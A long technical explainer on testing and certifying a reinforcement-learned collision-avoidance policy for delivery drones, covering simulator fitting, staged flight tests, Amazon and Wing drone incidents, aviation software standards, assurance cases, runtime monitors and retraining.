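The two measurements give an acceleration a of about 5.0 m/s² and a total delay t_d of about 0.45 s. The simulator had used 5.66 m/s² and 0.4 s. With the corrected values, the drone moves 1.8 m before the gull arrives, as it did in the flights. It has to slow to about 6.3 m/s to keep its 2.3 m margin.

One manoeuvre is rarely enough for a good fit. A delay of 0.50 s and an acceleration of 5.8 m/s² would fit the second measurement alone equally well. Engineers should fit the simulator to several kinds of manoeuvre together, then test it on flights they did not use for fitting.

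### Training in randomised simulators

The fitted values will still vary between drones, parcels and batteries. In domain randomisation, the training software gives the simulated drone different properties in each flight, so the policy cannot rely on any exact value. If the real drone's properties lie within the randomised range, it should behave like another simulated drone. Flight logs help to set a range wide enough to include the real drone, but not so wide that the policy becomes needlessly cautious.

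*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* trained its Crazyflie policy with randomised thrust, drag, command delay and delay in the onboard controller's feedback, and with disturbances to the drone's velocity. The policy then flew the real drone without further training.

*High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning* gives success rates for both simulated and real flights. During training, the policy received images and measurements with added noise, delay and dropouts. The researchers also had it command tilt and thrust instead of individual motor speeds, so that the real flight controller could absorb some of the difference between the drones. These are the results among fixed obstacles:

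| Target speed | Success in simulation (160 flights each) | Success in real indoor flights (40 each) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 96.25% | 97.5% |
| 7 m/s | 73.75% | 92.5% |

At 7 m/s, the drone succeeded in 37 of 40 real flights, compared with 73.75% of simulated ones, but the simulated courses were 64 m long and the real one 15 m. If the drone failed at the same rate per metre in both, the simulated result would correspond to 93% success over 15 m, or 87% over 30 m if each real trial went there and back. Both figures fall within the 95% confidence interval for the real flights, which is about 80% to 98%. The amount of clutter also differed, so the size of the gap between simulation and reality cannot be determined from these results. To measure it, the researchers would need to reproduce the indoor courses in the simulator and run the same policy through them.

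Domain randomisation covers only the differences that engineers think to include. Varying thrust and delay would not prepare a policy for a sensor that registers rain as the ground.

### From recorded data to live drones

A sensible test sequence replaces simulated parts with real ones a few at a time, so that engineers can trace a failure to the part they have just changed:

| Stage | What is real | What it can reveal | What it misses |
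|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed sensor data | Sensor recordings | Missed detections and poor tracks | How the view changes when the drone manoeuvres |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | Flight computer and software | Late commands and overloaded processors | Real airflow and sensor errors |
| Virtual intruders | The flying drone and the wind | Slow or weak manoeuvres | Missed detections |
| Foam targets | Drone, sensor and a soft object | Errors in the complete chain | Realistic flight by the target |
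| Live drones | Both aircraft | Conflicting manoeuvres and radio faults | Bird behaviour |

In hardware-in-the-loop testing, the drone's own computer runs on a bench while a simulator supplies its sensor inputs and responds to its commands. In virtual-intruder testing, the drone flies over an empty field while software adds an imaginary gull to the drone's list of tracked objects. The drone can then fly directly at the gull hundreds of times without danger.

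A foam target has to look like the real hazard to the drone's sensor as well as to a person. A foam gull makes the test too hard if it reflects radar or laser pulses more weakly than a real gull, and too easy if it reflects them more strongly. Engineers can compare the foam gull's signal with recordings of real gulls at the same distance, which would also help provide the evidence of equivalence that ASTM requires.

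Live tests should eventually include more than one hazard. On February 21, 2025, Amazon tested its MK30 delivery drone at a range in Pendleton, Oregon. Staff had deliberately placed a cart in the delivery area, and an employee flew another drone above the hovering MK30. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Amazon MK30, N265PA, accident occurred on February 21, 2025* (2025), the MK30 detected the other drone, descended and hit the cart. The MK30 stopped on the ground, then unexpectedly took off again, began to oscillate and crashed.

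The collision with the cart was probably induced, since the drone descended in response to the aircraft above it. A test with only the other drone would have looked like a success. Nobody was hurt, and test-range flights are meant to find such failures. It is not public whether the function that chose the descent was learned.

### Why bird encounters are hard to stage

Testers cannot control a wild gull's path. If they fly a drone at gulls until one comes close enough to test avoidance, they may injure the birds, lose the drone or drive a colony off its nests. The flights may also be illegal. In the United States, the Migratory Bird Treaty Act protects most native birds, including gulls, and the Airborne Hunting Act prohibits harassing birds from an aircraft. The EU's Birds Directive prohibits significant deliberate disturbance of wild birds, particularly while they are breeding. A trained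 falcon would be easier to control, but it would not fly like a gull and could still be hurt.

Engineers can test some parts of the problem separately. A sensor on a mast can record passing birds without approaching them, to measure how far away it detects them. A flapping robot can stand in for a bird in flight tests, although it will not react like one. Engineers can then feed recorded bird tracks to a flying drone as virtual intruders, but none of these tests shows how a real bird responds when the drone swerves.

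That evidence has to come from chance encounters in service. At the assumed rate of one bird encounter in ten flight hours, 300 encounters would take 3,000 hours, or six days for a fleet of 100 drones that each fly five hours a day. If birds are 25 times rarer, as the scaled BlueSky results suggest, the same fleet would need 150 days. An operator could begin over farmland. With 20 people outdoors per square kilometre, the earlier calculation gives 0.0015 expected deaths from bird strikes in 3,000 hours, even if the policy avoids no birds. The results would apply only partly to a suburb, where the drone may meet different birds.

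### Amazon's accidents in service and testing

The best-documented collisions in service happened in Tolleson, Arizona, on October 1, 2025, when two Amazon MK30 drones hit the same crane. NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N579PA* (2025), an unofficial copy of the NTSB's factual report, describes the events leading up to the first collision. Amazon's ground crew scanned the area from a rooftop at about 6:58 and found no obstructions. Workers put up the crane between 7:30 and 8:00, and the first drone hit it at 9:49. The second drone hit it at about 9:58, according to NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N791PA* (2025).

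The scan was less than three hours old, so even a map updated every morning would not have included the crane. The drones' planned height was about 200 ft (61 m), and the crane operator estimated that the crane reached 197 ft. He estimated that the drones hit it at 150 to 165 ft, but the first drone's last recorded height was about 200 ft, when it was still some 150 ft away from the crane. The drone may have descended just before the collision, or one of the figures may be wrong.

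The collisions happened in daylight, with calm wind and ten miles of visibility, so the weather does not explain them. The two failures were clearly not independent, because two drones of the same design hit the same crane on the same morning. Calculating the second flight's risk from the fleet's average collision rate would have greatly underestimated it. The impacts were nine minutes apart, so a procedure that immediately stopped other flights on the route after the first might have prevented the second.

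Niles reports in *Amazon on the Lookout for Moving Obstacles After Delivery Drones Hit Crane* that Amazon told CNN it was confident "there wasn't an issue with the drones or the technology that supports them". Amazon also added more visual inspections for cranes and similar obstructions. If the drones worked as designed, the design did not protect them from the crane, so the onboard system probably could not avoid cranes reliably. The NTSB's account does not describe what the avoidance function detected or did, and there is no public information on whether that function was learned.

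The first drone's battery came loose and caught fire on the ground. The earlier estimate of deaths per flight hour counts only people hit by a falling drone, so it leaves out deaths from such fires.

Two MK30s had already crashed during tests in Oregon in December 2024. According to DroneXL's *Amazon Resumes Drone Deliveries Days After Tolleson Crane Crash and Fire* (2025), the drones' LiDAR sensors misread rain as the ground, and the drones shut off their propellers more than 200 ft up. A software update had made the sensors more sensitive to rain. SupplyChainBrain's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* adds that when Amazon redesigned the drone, it removed the squat switches, which were a second way to detect a landing.

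These crashes involved landing detection, not avoidance, and it is not public whether the software that misread the rain was learned. But they show that a change to one component can invalidate earlier flight tests. An engineer who updates the sensor software should repeat the rain tests even if the avoidance policy stays the same.

A more recent accident involved a thin cable, one of the hardest obstacles to detect. On November 20, 2026, an MK30 made a delivery to a garden in Huntington Woods, Michigan. *Amazon Drone's Attempt to Deliver Shampoo Goes Horribly Wrong* (Kimmins, 2026) reports that the customer saw the drone begin to climb beneath a wire. The drone then hit a fibre-optic cable and lost a propeller. The Machine Record's *An Amazon Prime Air delivery drone struck a fiber-optic cable* reports that it landed on a neighbour's roof, tangled in power lines, and that nobody was injured.

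The FAA is investigating, and the cause is not yet known. It is also not public whether a learned function should have avoided the cable. Whatever the cause, a forward-facing camera gives no protection during a vertical climb. The example drone would need an upward-facing sensor, and engineers would have to test it by approaching thin cables from below.

A count of published NTSB reports would underestimate how often delivery drones hit things, because the NTSB does not investigate every incident. FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* reports that the FAA investigated another MK30 incident in Waco, Texas, but the NTSB declined to. The damage was minor.

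### Bird attacks on delivery drones

In 2021, ravens repeatedly attacked delivery drones operated by Wing in Canberra, Australia. AVweb's *Raven Attacks Suspend Drone Delivery Service* describes a customer's video in which a raven approaches a drone from behind, seizes one of the structures that hold its rotors, and lets go after a brief struggle. The drone then steadies itself and delivers the customer's coffee.

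Wing suspended deliveries near the nest and resumed them once the young ravens had left it. An ornithologist quoted by Australian Aviation said the ravens were defending their young, as they would against an eagle, and that this behaviour lasted four or five weeks. It is not public whether Wing's drones had a learned avoidance function or if any avoidance function responded to the attack.

A drone with a rear-facing sensor has more time to react to an attack from behind than to a head-on encounter. A raven flying at 18 m/s would take ten seconds to close a 30 m gap to the example drone at cruising speed. But the raven can follow every swerve, so the extra time may not help. Wing's decision to keep away from the nest for a few weeks was probably more effective than any manoeuvre. The drone survived, so contact with a bird does not always bring a drone down, but one video is not enough to estimate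 how often it does.

A large total of miles flown is also not enough to measure collision avoidance. Zipline's network has flown more than 130 million autonomous miles, according to Scientific American, mostly with fixed-wing aircraft, which move quite differently from a multirotor. Nobody can calculate how often these aircraft avoided a collision without a count of their encounters.

When TCAS or ACAS X orders an airliner to manoeuvre, it broadcasts a record of the order and the other aircraft involved, which regulators and researchers use to find faults. A drone operator could keep similar records by logging every track, manoeuvre and miss distance. The logs should also include encounters in which the collision avoidance policy did nothing. To find the birds that the drone never detected, the operator would need a separate sensor, such as a ground radar.

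## Building the certification case for a learned component

Aviation authorities usually approve aircraft software by examining how engineers developed it as well as how it performs. The main standard, DO-178C, works well for code that people write from requirements but badly for a network that learns its behaviour. Its counterpart for machine learning is still a draft, so an applicant has to agree with the authority on much of the evidence to submit.

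### Why DO-178C fits a neural network badly

Under DO-178C, engineers break each requirement into smaller ones until a programmer can turn them into code. Suppose the example drone must move left when a gull is close and to the right of its path. In hand-written software, a reviewer can find the line that compares the gull's position with the path and check it against that requirement. For more critical software, testers must also show that their tests ran every line.

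A neural network's code only multiplies, adds and applies simple functions such as ReLUs. The same code can steer a drone away from gulls or towards them, depending on the weights, and no single weight corresponds to a requirement. According to the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in 2024, engineers can trace requirements only as far as the definition of the network. They can still use DO-178C to show that the drone's computer runs the network correctly, but not that the network meets the requirements for collision avoidance.

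Test coverage loses its meaning too. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, point out that one test can achieve 100% coverage, because every input passes through the whole network. The toy policy from the discussion of solvers shows the problem:

y = max(0, 2x − 1) − max(0, 1 − x)

A test with the gull 0.75 m to the right runs all of this code and gives y = 0.25, so the drone correctly moves left. With the gull at 0.5 m, the same code gives y = −0.5 and the drone moves towards the gull.

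The mismatch is smaller for less critical software. Aviation uses five design assurance levels, from A for software whose failure could be catastrophic to E for software with no effect on safety. The FAA suggests that level D may be appropriate for systems on small drones that could cause a loss of control. DO-178C requires no code coverage at that level, so engineers would mainly have to test the software against its high-level requirements. But deciding which tests are enough is the hardest part for a policy that has to avoid any gull from any direction.

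### Guidance from Europe and the United States

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) began by writing general guidance, while the FAA prefers to learn from individual projects. Neither approach yet gives a settled route for a policy trained by reinforcement learning:

| Document | Status | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 02 | Published in March 2024 | Not fully addressed |
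| EASA Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Proposed in June 2026, comments closed on August 12 | Included |
| EASA rulemaking proposal NPA 2025-07 | Proposed on November 10, 2025 | Left for later |
| SAE ARP6983 / EUROCAE ED-324 | Draft, due on December 31, 2026 | Left for the second issue |
| FAA roadmap, Version I | Published in 2024 | No specific method, evidence agreed project by project |

EASA's concept papers are guidance for early applicants. Issue 02 covers AI that assists people or works under their oversight. Proposed Issue 03 (EASA, 2026) extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to a third category, advanced automation. The example drone's policy probably belongs in that category, because the drone has about a second to avoid a head-on gull, too little time for a remote pilot to intervene.

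NPA 2025-07 is meant to become regulation. EASA wrote this general set of specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the specifications to the rules for each part of aviation, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. EASA lists drone manufacturers among those affected by this rulemaking. But EASA (2026) did not include the second proposal when it summarized its recent work for Asia-Pacific authorities in September.

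SAE International and EUROCAE's joint standard, ARP6983 / ED-324, is closer to what DO-178C does for ordinary software. In their 2025 presentation to the FAA, also titled *ARP6983 / ED-324*, the committee limited the standard's first issue to networks that learn offline from labelled examples and to criticality levels no higher than C. The example drone's policy could meet the criticality limit and still be outside the scope because of how it was trained. At that time, the committee aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the end of December for the standard and June 2027 for a separate report on what it lacks for reinforcement learning.

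An applicant might try to get around the standard's requirement for learning from labelled examples by training one policy with reinforcement learning, then using its commands as labels to train a second network. However, an accurate copy would reproduce the original policy's faults, such as turning towards gulls, so the applicant would still need evidence about the original.

The FAA's best-documented approval of a neural network is for a much easier task than collision avoidance. Collins Aerospace used a small network, at level D, to recommend cruising altitudes to pilots. A pilot can ignore a poor recommendation, whereas nobody can correct the example drone's swerve in time. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, report that the company described the network's operating conditions, training data and test results, and agreed with the FAA on how these would satisfy the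 existing rules.

The FAA also worries that ED-324 concentrates on the development process instead of the finished network. The concern is fair for the example drone, because engineers could document every training run perfectly and still produce a bad policy. But process records help engineers find mistakes that don't show up in test results, such as test encounters that were also used in training.

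### What the guidance would require of the example drone

#### Operational design domain

The applicant first has to define the conditions in which the policy will work. For the example drone, part of the definition might be:

| Condition | Limit | How the operator applies it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 6 m/s where gulls are likely | The flight controller caps the speed |
| Weather | Daylight, no rain or mist, light wind | Staff check the forecast and the conditions at launch |
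| Payload and battery | Enough thrust left for a full swerve | The drone checks both before take-off |
| Birds | Single birds at up to 15 m/s, turning at up to 3 m/s² | The operator compares this with tracks recorded in service |

The operator can enforce the first three rows, but cannot stop a gull from turning harder than 3 m/s². That limit is an assumption, so the applicant has to give evidence for it. The domain also has to include unmapped obstacles. An operator who excluded them would have no evidence about a construction crane that went up that morning, as one did in Tolleson.

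#### Data

EASA expects applicants to show that their data are complete, accurate and representative of the operational domain. A policy trained by reinforcement learning generates most of its data by flying in a simulator, so these requirements have to apply to the encounter models and the simulator too.

Completeness takes many encounters. Suppose an engineer divides the domain into three wind bands, four kinds of light, eight approach directions and four bird behaviours, which makes 384 combinations. Testing each with 300 encounters, enough to show a failure rate below about 1% if no failures occur, takes 115,200 encounters. If the engineer instead drew the same number at random, a combination that occurs once in 10,000 encounters would appear only about 12 times.

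#### Learning assurance

Learning assurance is EASA's term for planned work to build confidence that engineers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a W-shaped process that adds a cycle of data preparation, training and testing to the usual cycle of design and verification.

For the example drone, the engineers would record the simulator version, the encounter models, the reward function and the settings of each training run, so they could trace a bad swerve to its cause. An error in the reward function matters as much as an error in the data. If the crash penalty is too small, for instance, training can work as designed and still produce a policy that takes dangerous shortcuts.

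Engineers also have to show that the network on the drone behaves like the one they trained. Training normally uses high-precision arithmetic, but a small drone may store each weight in only 8 bits. Engineers can run both versions on the same recorded encounters and compare the outputs. A small difference matters mainly when it changes the maneuver, such as from a left swerve to a right one.

#### Generalisation

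Generalisation means performing well on encounters that the policy did not meet in training. EASA asks for a numerical bound on how much worse the performance could be. The simplest bound comes from a separate test. If the frozen policy fails in a share f of n independent, unseen encounters, then with 95% confidence its true failure rate is at most

f + √(ln 20 / (2n))

With 15,000 encounters, the second term is one percentage point. If none of the encounters ends in failure, the 3/n rule gives a much tighter limit of 0.02%.

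A bound based on the training encounters is much harder to get, because training selected the network precisely for doing well on them. If training could have produced any of M different networks, the formula becomes

f + √(ln(20M) / (2n))

The Crazyflie policy discussed earlier has about 131,000 weights. If each were stored in 8 bits, ln M would be about 726,000, and a margin of one percentage point would require 3.6 billion training encounters. Some theoretical methods give better bounds, but a separate test usually provides more practical evidence for a network of this size.

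Both formulas hold only if the encounters in service come from the same distribution as those in the simulator. If real gulls turn more sharply than simulated ones, neither bound applies.

The FAA has also told industry that it expects evidence of a network's sensitivity, meaning how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. An engineer could test this by moving a simulated gull 10 cm and counting how often the drone switches the side it swerves to. Some switches are unavoidable when the gull is directly ahead, but they should be rare elsewhere.

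#### Monitoring in service

EASA suggests that authorities ask how an applicant will detect worsening performance and changes in the data after deployment. Collisions are too rare to be a good early warning, so the operator should also compare actual encounters with the encounter model.

Suppose 10% of bird encounters in the model are head-on, but 35 of the first 200 in service are. The model predicts about 20, and a count of 35 or more would occur in fewer than one in 1,000 such samples if the model were correct. The operator has good reason to slow the drones down and recalculate the risk ratio, even if no drone has hit a bird.

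### Why a company cannot copy the ACAS X route

ACAS X shows how regulators have accepted a computer-optimized policy. Katz and colleagues describe the steps for ACAS Xa, the airliner version:

1. A committee of regulators, manufacturers, operators, pilots and air traffic controllers agrees on a performance standard, DO-385A. It includes the decision logic itself, as code in the programming language Julia.
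2. Other groups test the logic independently, and the committee discusses their results before publication.
3. The FAA issues a technical standard order, TSO-C219, which tells manufacturers how to build compliant equipment. EASA issues its own equivalent.
4. A manufacturer shows that the equipment works safely on a particular type of aircraft and receives a certificate to install it.

A manufacturer of ACAS Xa equipment therefore has to show that its product follows the published logic, but not that the logic is safe enough, because the committee has already examined that. A company with a private network has to make both arguments itself.

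The company could publish the network's weights, but competitors could then copy the product. Publication would also help less than it did for ACAS X, because reviewers can look up the score for every manoeuvre in the ACAS X table, whereas they could learn little from a network's weights without running it. And if the company retrained the network every few months, a committee could hardly reach a new consensus each time.

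ACAS X is also a weaker precedent for machine learning than it may seem. Its logic table comes from the backward calculation described earlier, not from training, although the FAA describes the system's risk models as "developed through machine learning".

Companies could still copy part of the process. A committee could publish the encounter models, the test procedure and the required risk ratio for birds. Each company could keep its network private, and independent testers would run it without seeing its weights. ASTM F3442 already does something similar for avoiding crewed aircraft, setting performance limits without prescribing an algorithm.

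### A gap in F3442

As explained earlier, the risk ratios that ASTM sets in F3442 exclude failures, and its limit on hazardously misleading information concerns undetected faults in software and hardware. The standard does not discuss neural networks here, but its wording appears to leave a gap:

| Why the drone turns towards a helicopter | Counted in the measured risk ratio? | Counted as misleading information? |
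|---|---|---|
| A memory fault has changed a weight | No | Yes |
| The network is intact, and the test encounters include the situation | Yes | No |
| The network is intact, and the test encounters leave the situation out | No | No |

The third row is the most serious. Suppose the sun is low behind the helicopter in 5% of real encounters, and the network turns the wrong way in 40% of those. Glare would then cause wrong turns in 2% of all encounters. If the simulator does not reproduce glare, the measured risk ratio includes none of these wrong turns.

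Even in the second row, a system can meet the risk-ratio limit while making wrong turns more often than the limit on misleading information would allow. If one encounter in ten would end in a near mid-air collision (NMAC) without avoidance, and a quarter of the wrong turns cause one, the wrong turns add at most 0.05 to the risk ratio. A system at 0.20 would then rise to no more than 0.25, which is within the limit of 0.30. If the drone encounters a crewed aircraft once every 20 flight hours, it makes a wrong turn once per 1,000 hours. That is ten times the Class 2 limit for misleading information, so the system would fail the standard if a memory fault caused those turns.

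Inputs that are extremely rare in service pose little risk. A wrong turn in one encounter out of 20,000 would happen once in 400,000 flight hours, which is far below the limit. The danger comes from inputs that are common in service but rare in the simulator.

An authority could close the gap by counting every hazardous turn in simulation and in flight, whether or not it leads to an NMAC, and applying the misleading-information limit to the total. It could instead treat a wrong output as a software fault. This reading has some support, because SAE International and EUROCAE describe a deployed network as software that is "either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified. But it is less practical, because engineers usually find software faults by analysing how each part can fail, and the FAA warns that a network's abnormal behaviour "may not be identified, or even identifiable"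 in such an analysis.

### Claims, evidence and doubts

An applicant can combine this evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that links each safety claim to the evidence for it. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS, an existing method for building such arguments, to reinforcement learning. Its example is a wheeled vehicle that must reach a goal without colliding.

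For the example drone, the main claim might be that bird strikes cause no more than half a death per million flight hours over the suburb. Some of the supporting claims would be:

| Claim | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The drone detects gulls early enough | Sensor recordings of passing gulls | The sensors may fail together |
| The bird risk ratio is at most 0.10 | Simulation with a separately built encounter model | Real gulls may turn more sharply |
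| The drone can fly the swerve | Flights against virtual gulls | The tests may not have included the weakest battery |
| The drone meets at most one bird in ten flight hours | Flight logs | The logs leave out birds that the drone never detected |

Safety engineers call an entry in the last column a defeater, meaning anything that could undermine a claim. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) propose a standard form that records which claim the defeater affects, why it matters, who raised it, when and where it applies, and what the applicant has done about it. They note that several published defeaters amount to "Unless it doesn't work," which is too vague to be useful.

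One of the example cards concerns a small drone whose detect-and-avoid system combines ADS-B, radar and a camera. The safety argument is that the combination is reliable because the sensors back each other up. The card's objection is that, when the sensors are badly calibrated, combining them can amplify the errors they share, and the system may switch back and forth between avoiding an object and ignoring it.

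The proposed remedy keeps the camera from pointing too close to the sun, but some drones cannot use it, and it would not correct a badly calibrated radar. The card therefore stays open and records a remaining risk of missed intruders. Its flight figures are weak evidence, so the card is more useful as an example of how to write down a doubt. It reports late manoeuvres in two of eight test flights and the same problem in 15% of 100 missions, without explaining how the two figures are related.

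The same doubt can be put into numbers for the example drone. Suppose it carries a camera and a LiDAR, and each misses one gull in ten. If the misses were independent, both sensors would miss the same gull only 1% of the time. But suppose the drone spends a tenth of its flying time in mist, where each sensor misses 55% of gulls, compared with 5% in clear air. Each still misses 10% on average. These are the results if the misses are independent within each kind of weather, and the policy has a risk ratio of 0.05 for the gulls it is told about:

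| Conditions | Gulls that both sensors miss | Overall risk ratio |
|---|---|---|
| If all misses were independent | 1% | 0.06 |
| Clear air and mist together | 3.3% | 0.08 |
| Mist only | 30% | 0.34 |

The drone meets the limit of 0.10 on average but fails it badly in mist. The applicant could exclude mist from the operational design domain, but would then need a reliable way to detect mist before and during each flight.

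Gohar and colleagues warn that applicants may list minor doubts and leave out serious ones to make their case look stronger. An authority can reduce this risk by having independent reviewers, including people who know how gulls behave, write some of the doubts.

### Crediting a monitor or assuring the network

Applicants disagree with authorities, and with each other, about how much a simple monitor should reduce the evidence needed for the network it monitors. The argument for the monitor is that engineers can verify a few hundred lines of conventional code by standard methods. If the monitor prevents a collision whatever the network commands, the network's mistakes affect only the drone's efficiency. ASTM F3269 follows this reasoning.

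Bezzecchi and colleagues report a stricter position from EASA, which does not lower the assurance level of a network "simply because" it is part of a larger system. The FAA gave the Collins network no such reduction either. An applicant might still seek credit for an independent monitor by arguing, in the safety assessment of the whole drone, that the monitor makes a network error less dangerous. EASA also expects additional safety measures where engineers cannot fully explain a network.

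The credit an applicant can claim for a monitor should depend on the hazard. A monitor can stop the example drone in front of a mast, but it cannot guarantee that the drone avoids a gull. The applicant could therefore claim credit for the monitor against masts but would still need full evidence about the network's response to birds.

Even for masts, the credit depends on what the monitor shares with the network. Suppose the network steers towards a mast once in 100 flight hours and the monitor fails to respond to one in 1,000 of these mistakes. If the two failures are independent, the drone hits a mast once in 100,000 flight hours. But if the monitor uses the same camera as the network, and one in ten of the network's mistakes happens because the camera missed the mast, the monitor will miss those masts too. The drone then hits a mast about once every 1,000 hours, twice the rate of one per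 2,000 hours allowed in the suburban example. Giving the monitor its own sensor would improve safety more than verifying its code to a higher level.

### What retraining does to an approval

The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. An applicant can test a fixed network before approval, but a network that learned during flight would soon differ from the approved version. The FAA treats learning systems as a research topic that may need new regulations.

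An operator can still collect data from encounters in service, retrain the policy on the ground and install the new version, but the FAA requires safety assurance for each new version. This limits how often the operator can update the fleet and delays corrections. An operator who finds a dangerous fault should therefore restrict flights at once instead of waiting for a new network.

Retraining affects more of the certification evidence than an ordinary software change does. When a programmer corrects one function, engineers can often show that the rest of the program is unaffected. Retraining can change every weight, so a policy retrained to avoid construction cranes may become worse at avoiding gulls.

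| Evidence | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Bird and drone encounter models | Still valid if the operating conditions are the same |
| Detection range of the sensors | Still valid if the sensors and tracker are the same |
| Tests of the monitor's own code | Still valid |
| Proofs about the network | Engineers must repeat them |
| Risk ratios for each hazard | Engineers must measure them again |
| Flights with the complete system | Engineers must repeat a sample |

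Much of the repeated work is automatic, and the FAA says assurance methods should be proportionate for revisions. The applicant and the authority could agree in advance which tests each new version has to pass. As with the first version, the final test should use encounters that nobody used to choose or adjust the policy.

A hardware update can also affect the approval, even when the weights stay the same. A slower onboard processor, for example, would delay every swerve. Under EASA's guidance, an applicant who changes the processor must analyze which evidence the change affects.

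ASTM F3442 requires the operator to restrict software changes to authorized people, tell the remote pilot about each change and confirm that the new software is uncorrupted. The operator can confirm this with a checksum, a short number calculated from the file. A matching checksum shows that the drone has received the intended network, but not that the network was trained well.

Operators rarely update a whole fleet at once, so drones running the old and new versions may meet in the air. Each version might avoid copies of itself but steer to the same side as the other. The applicant should simulate encounters between the two versions before the first drone receives the update.
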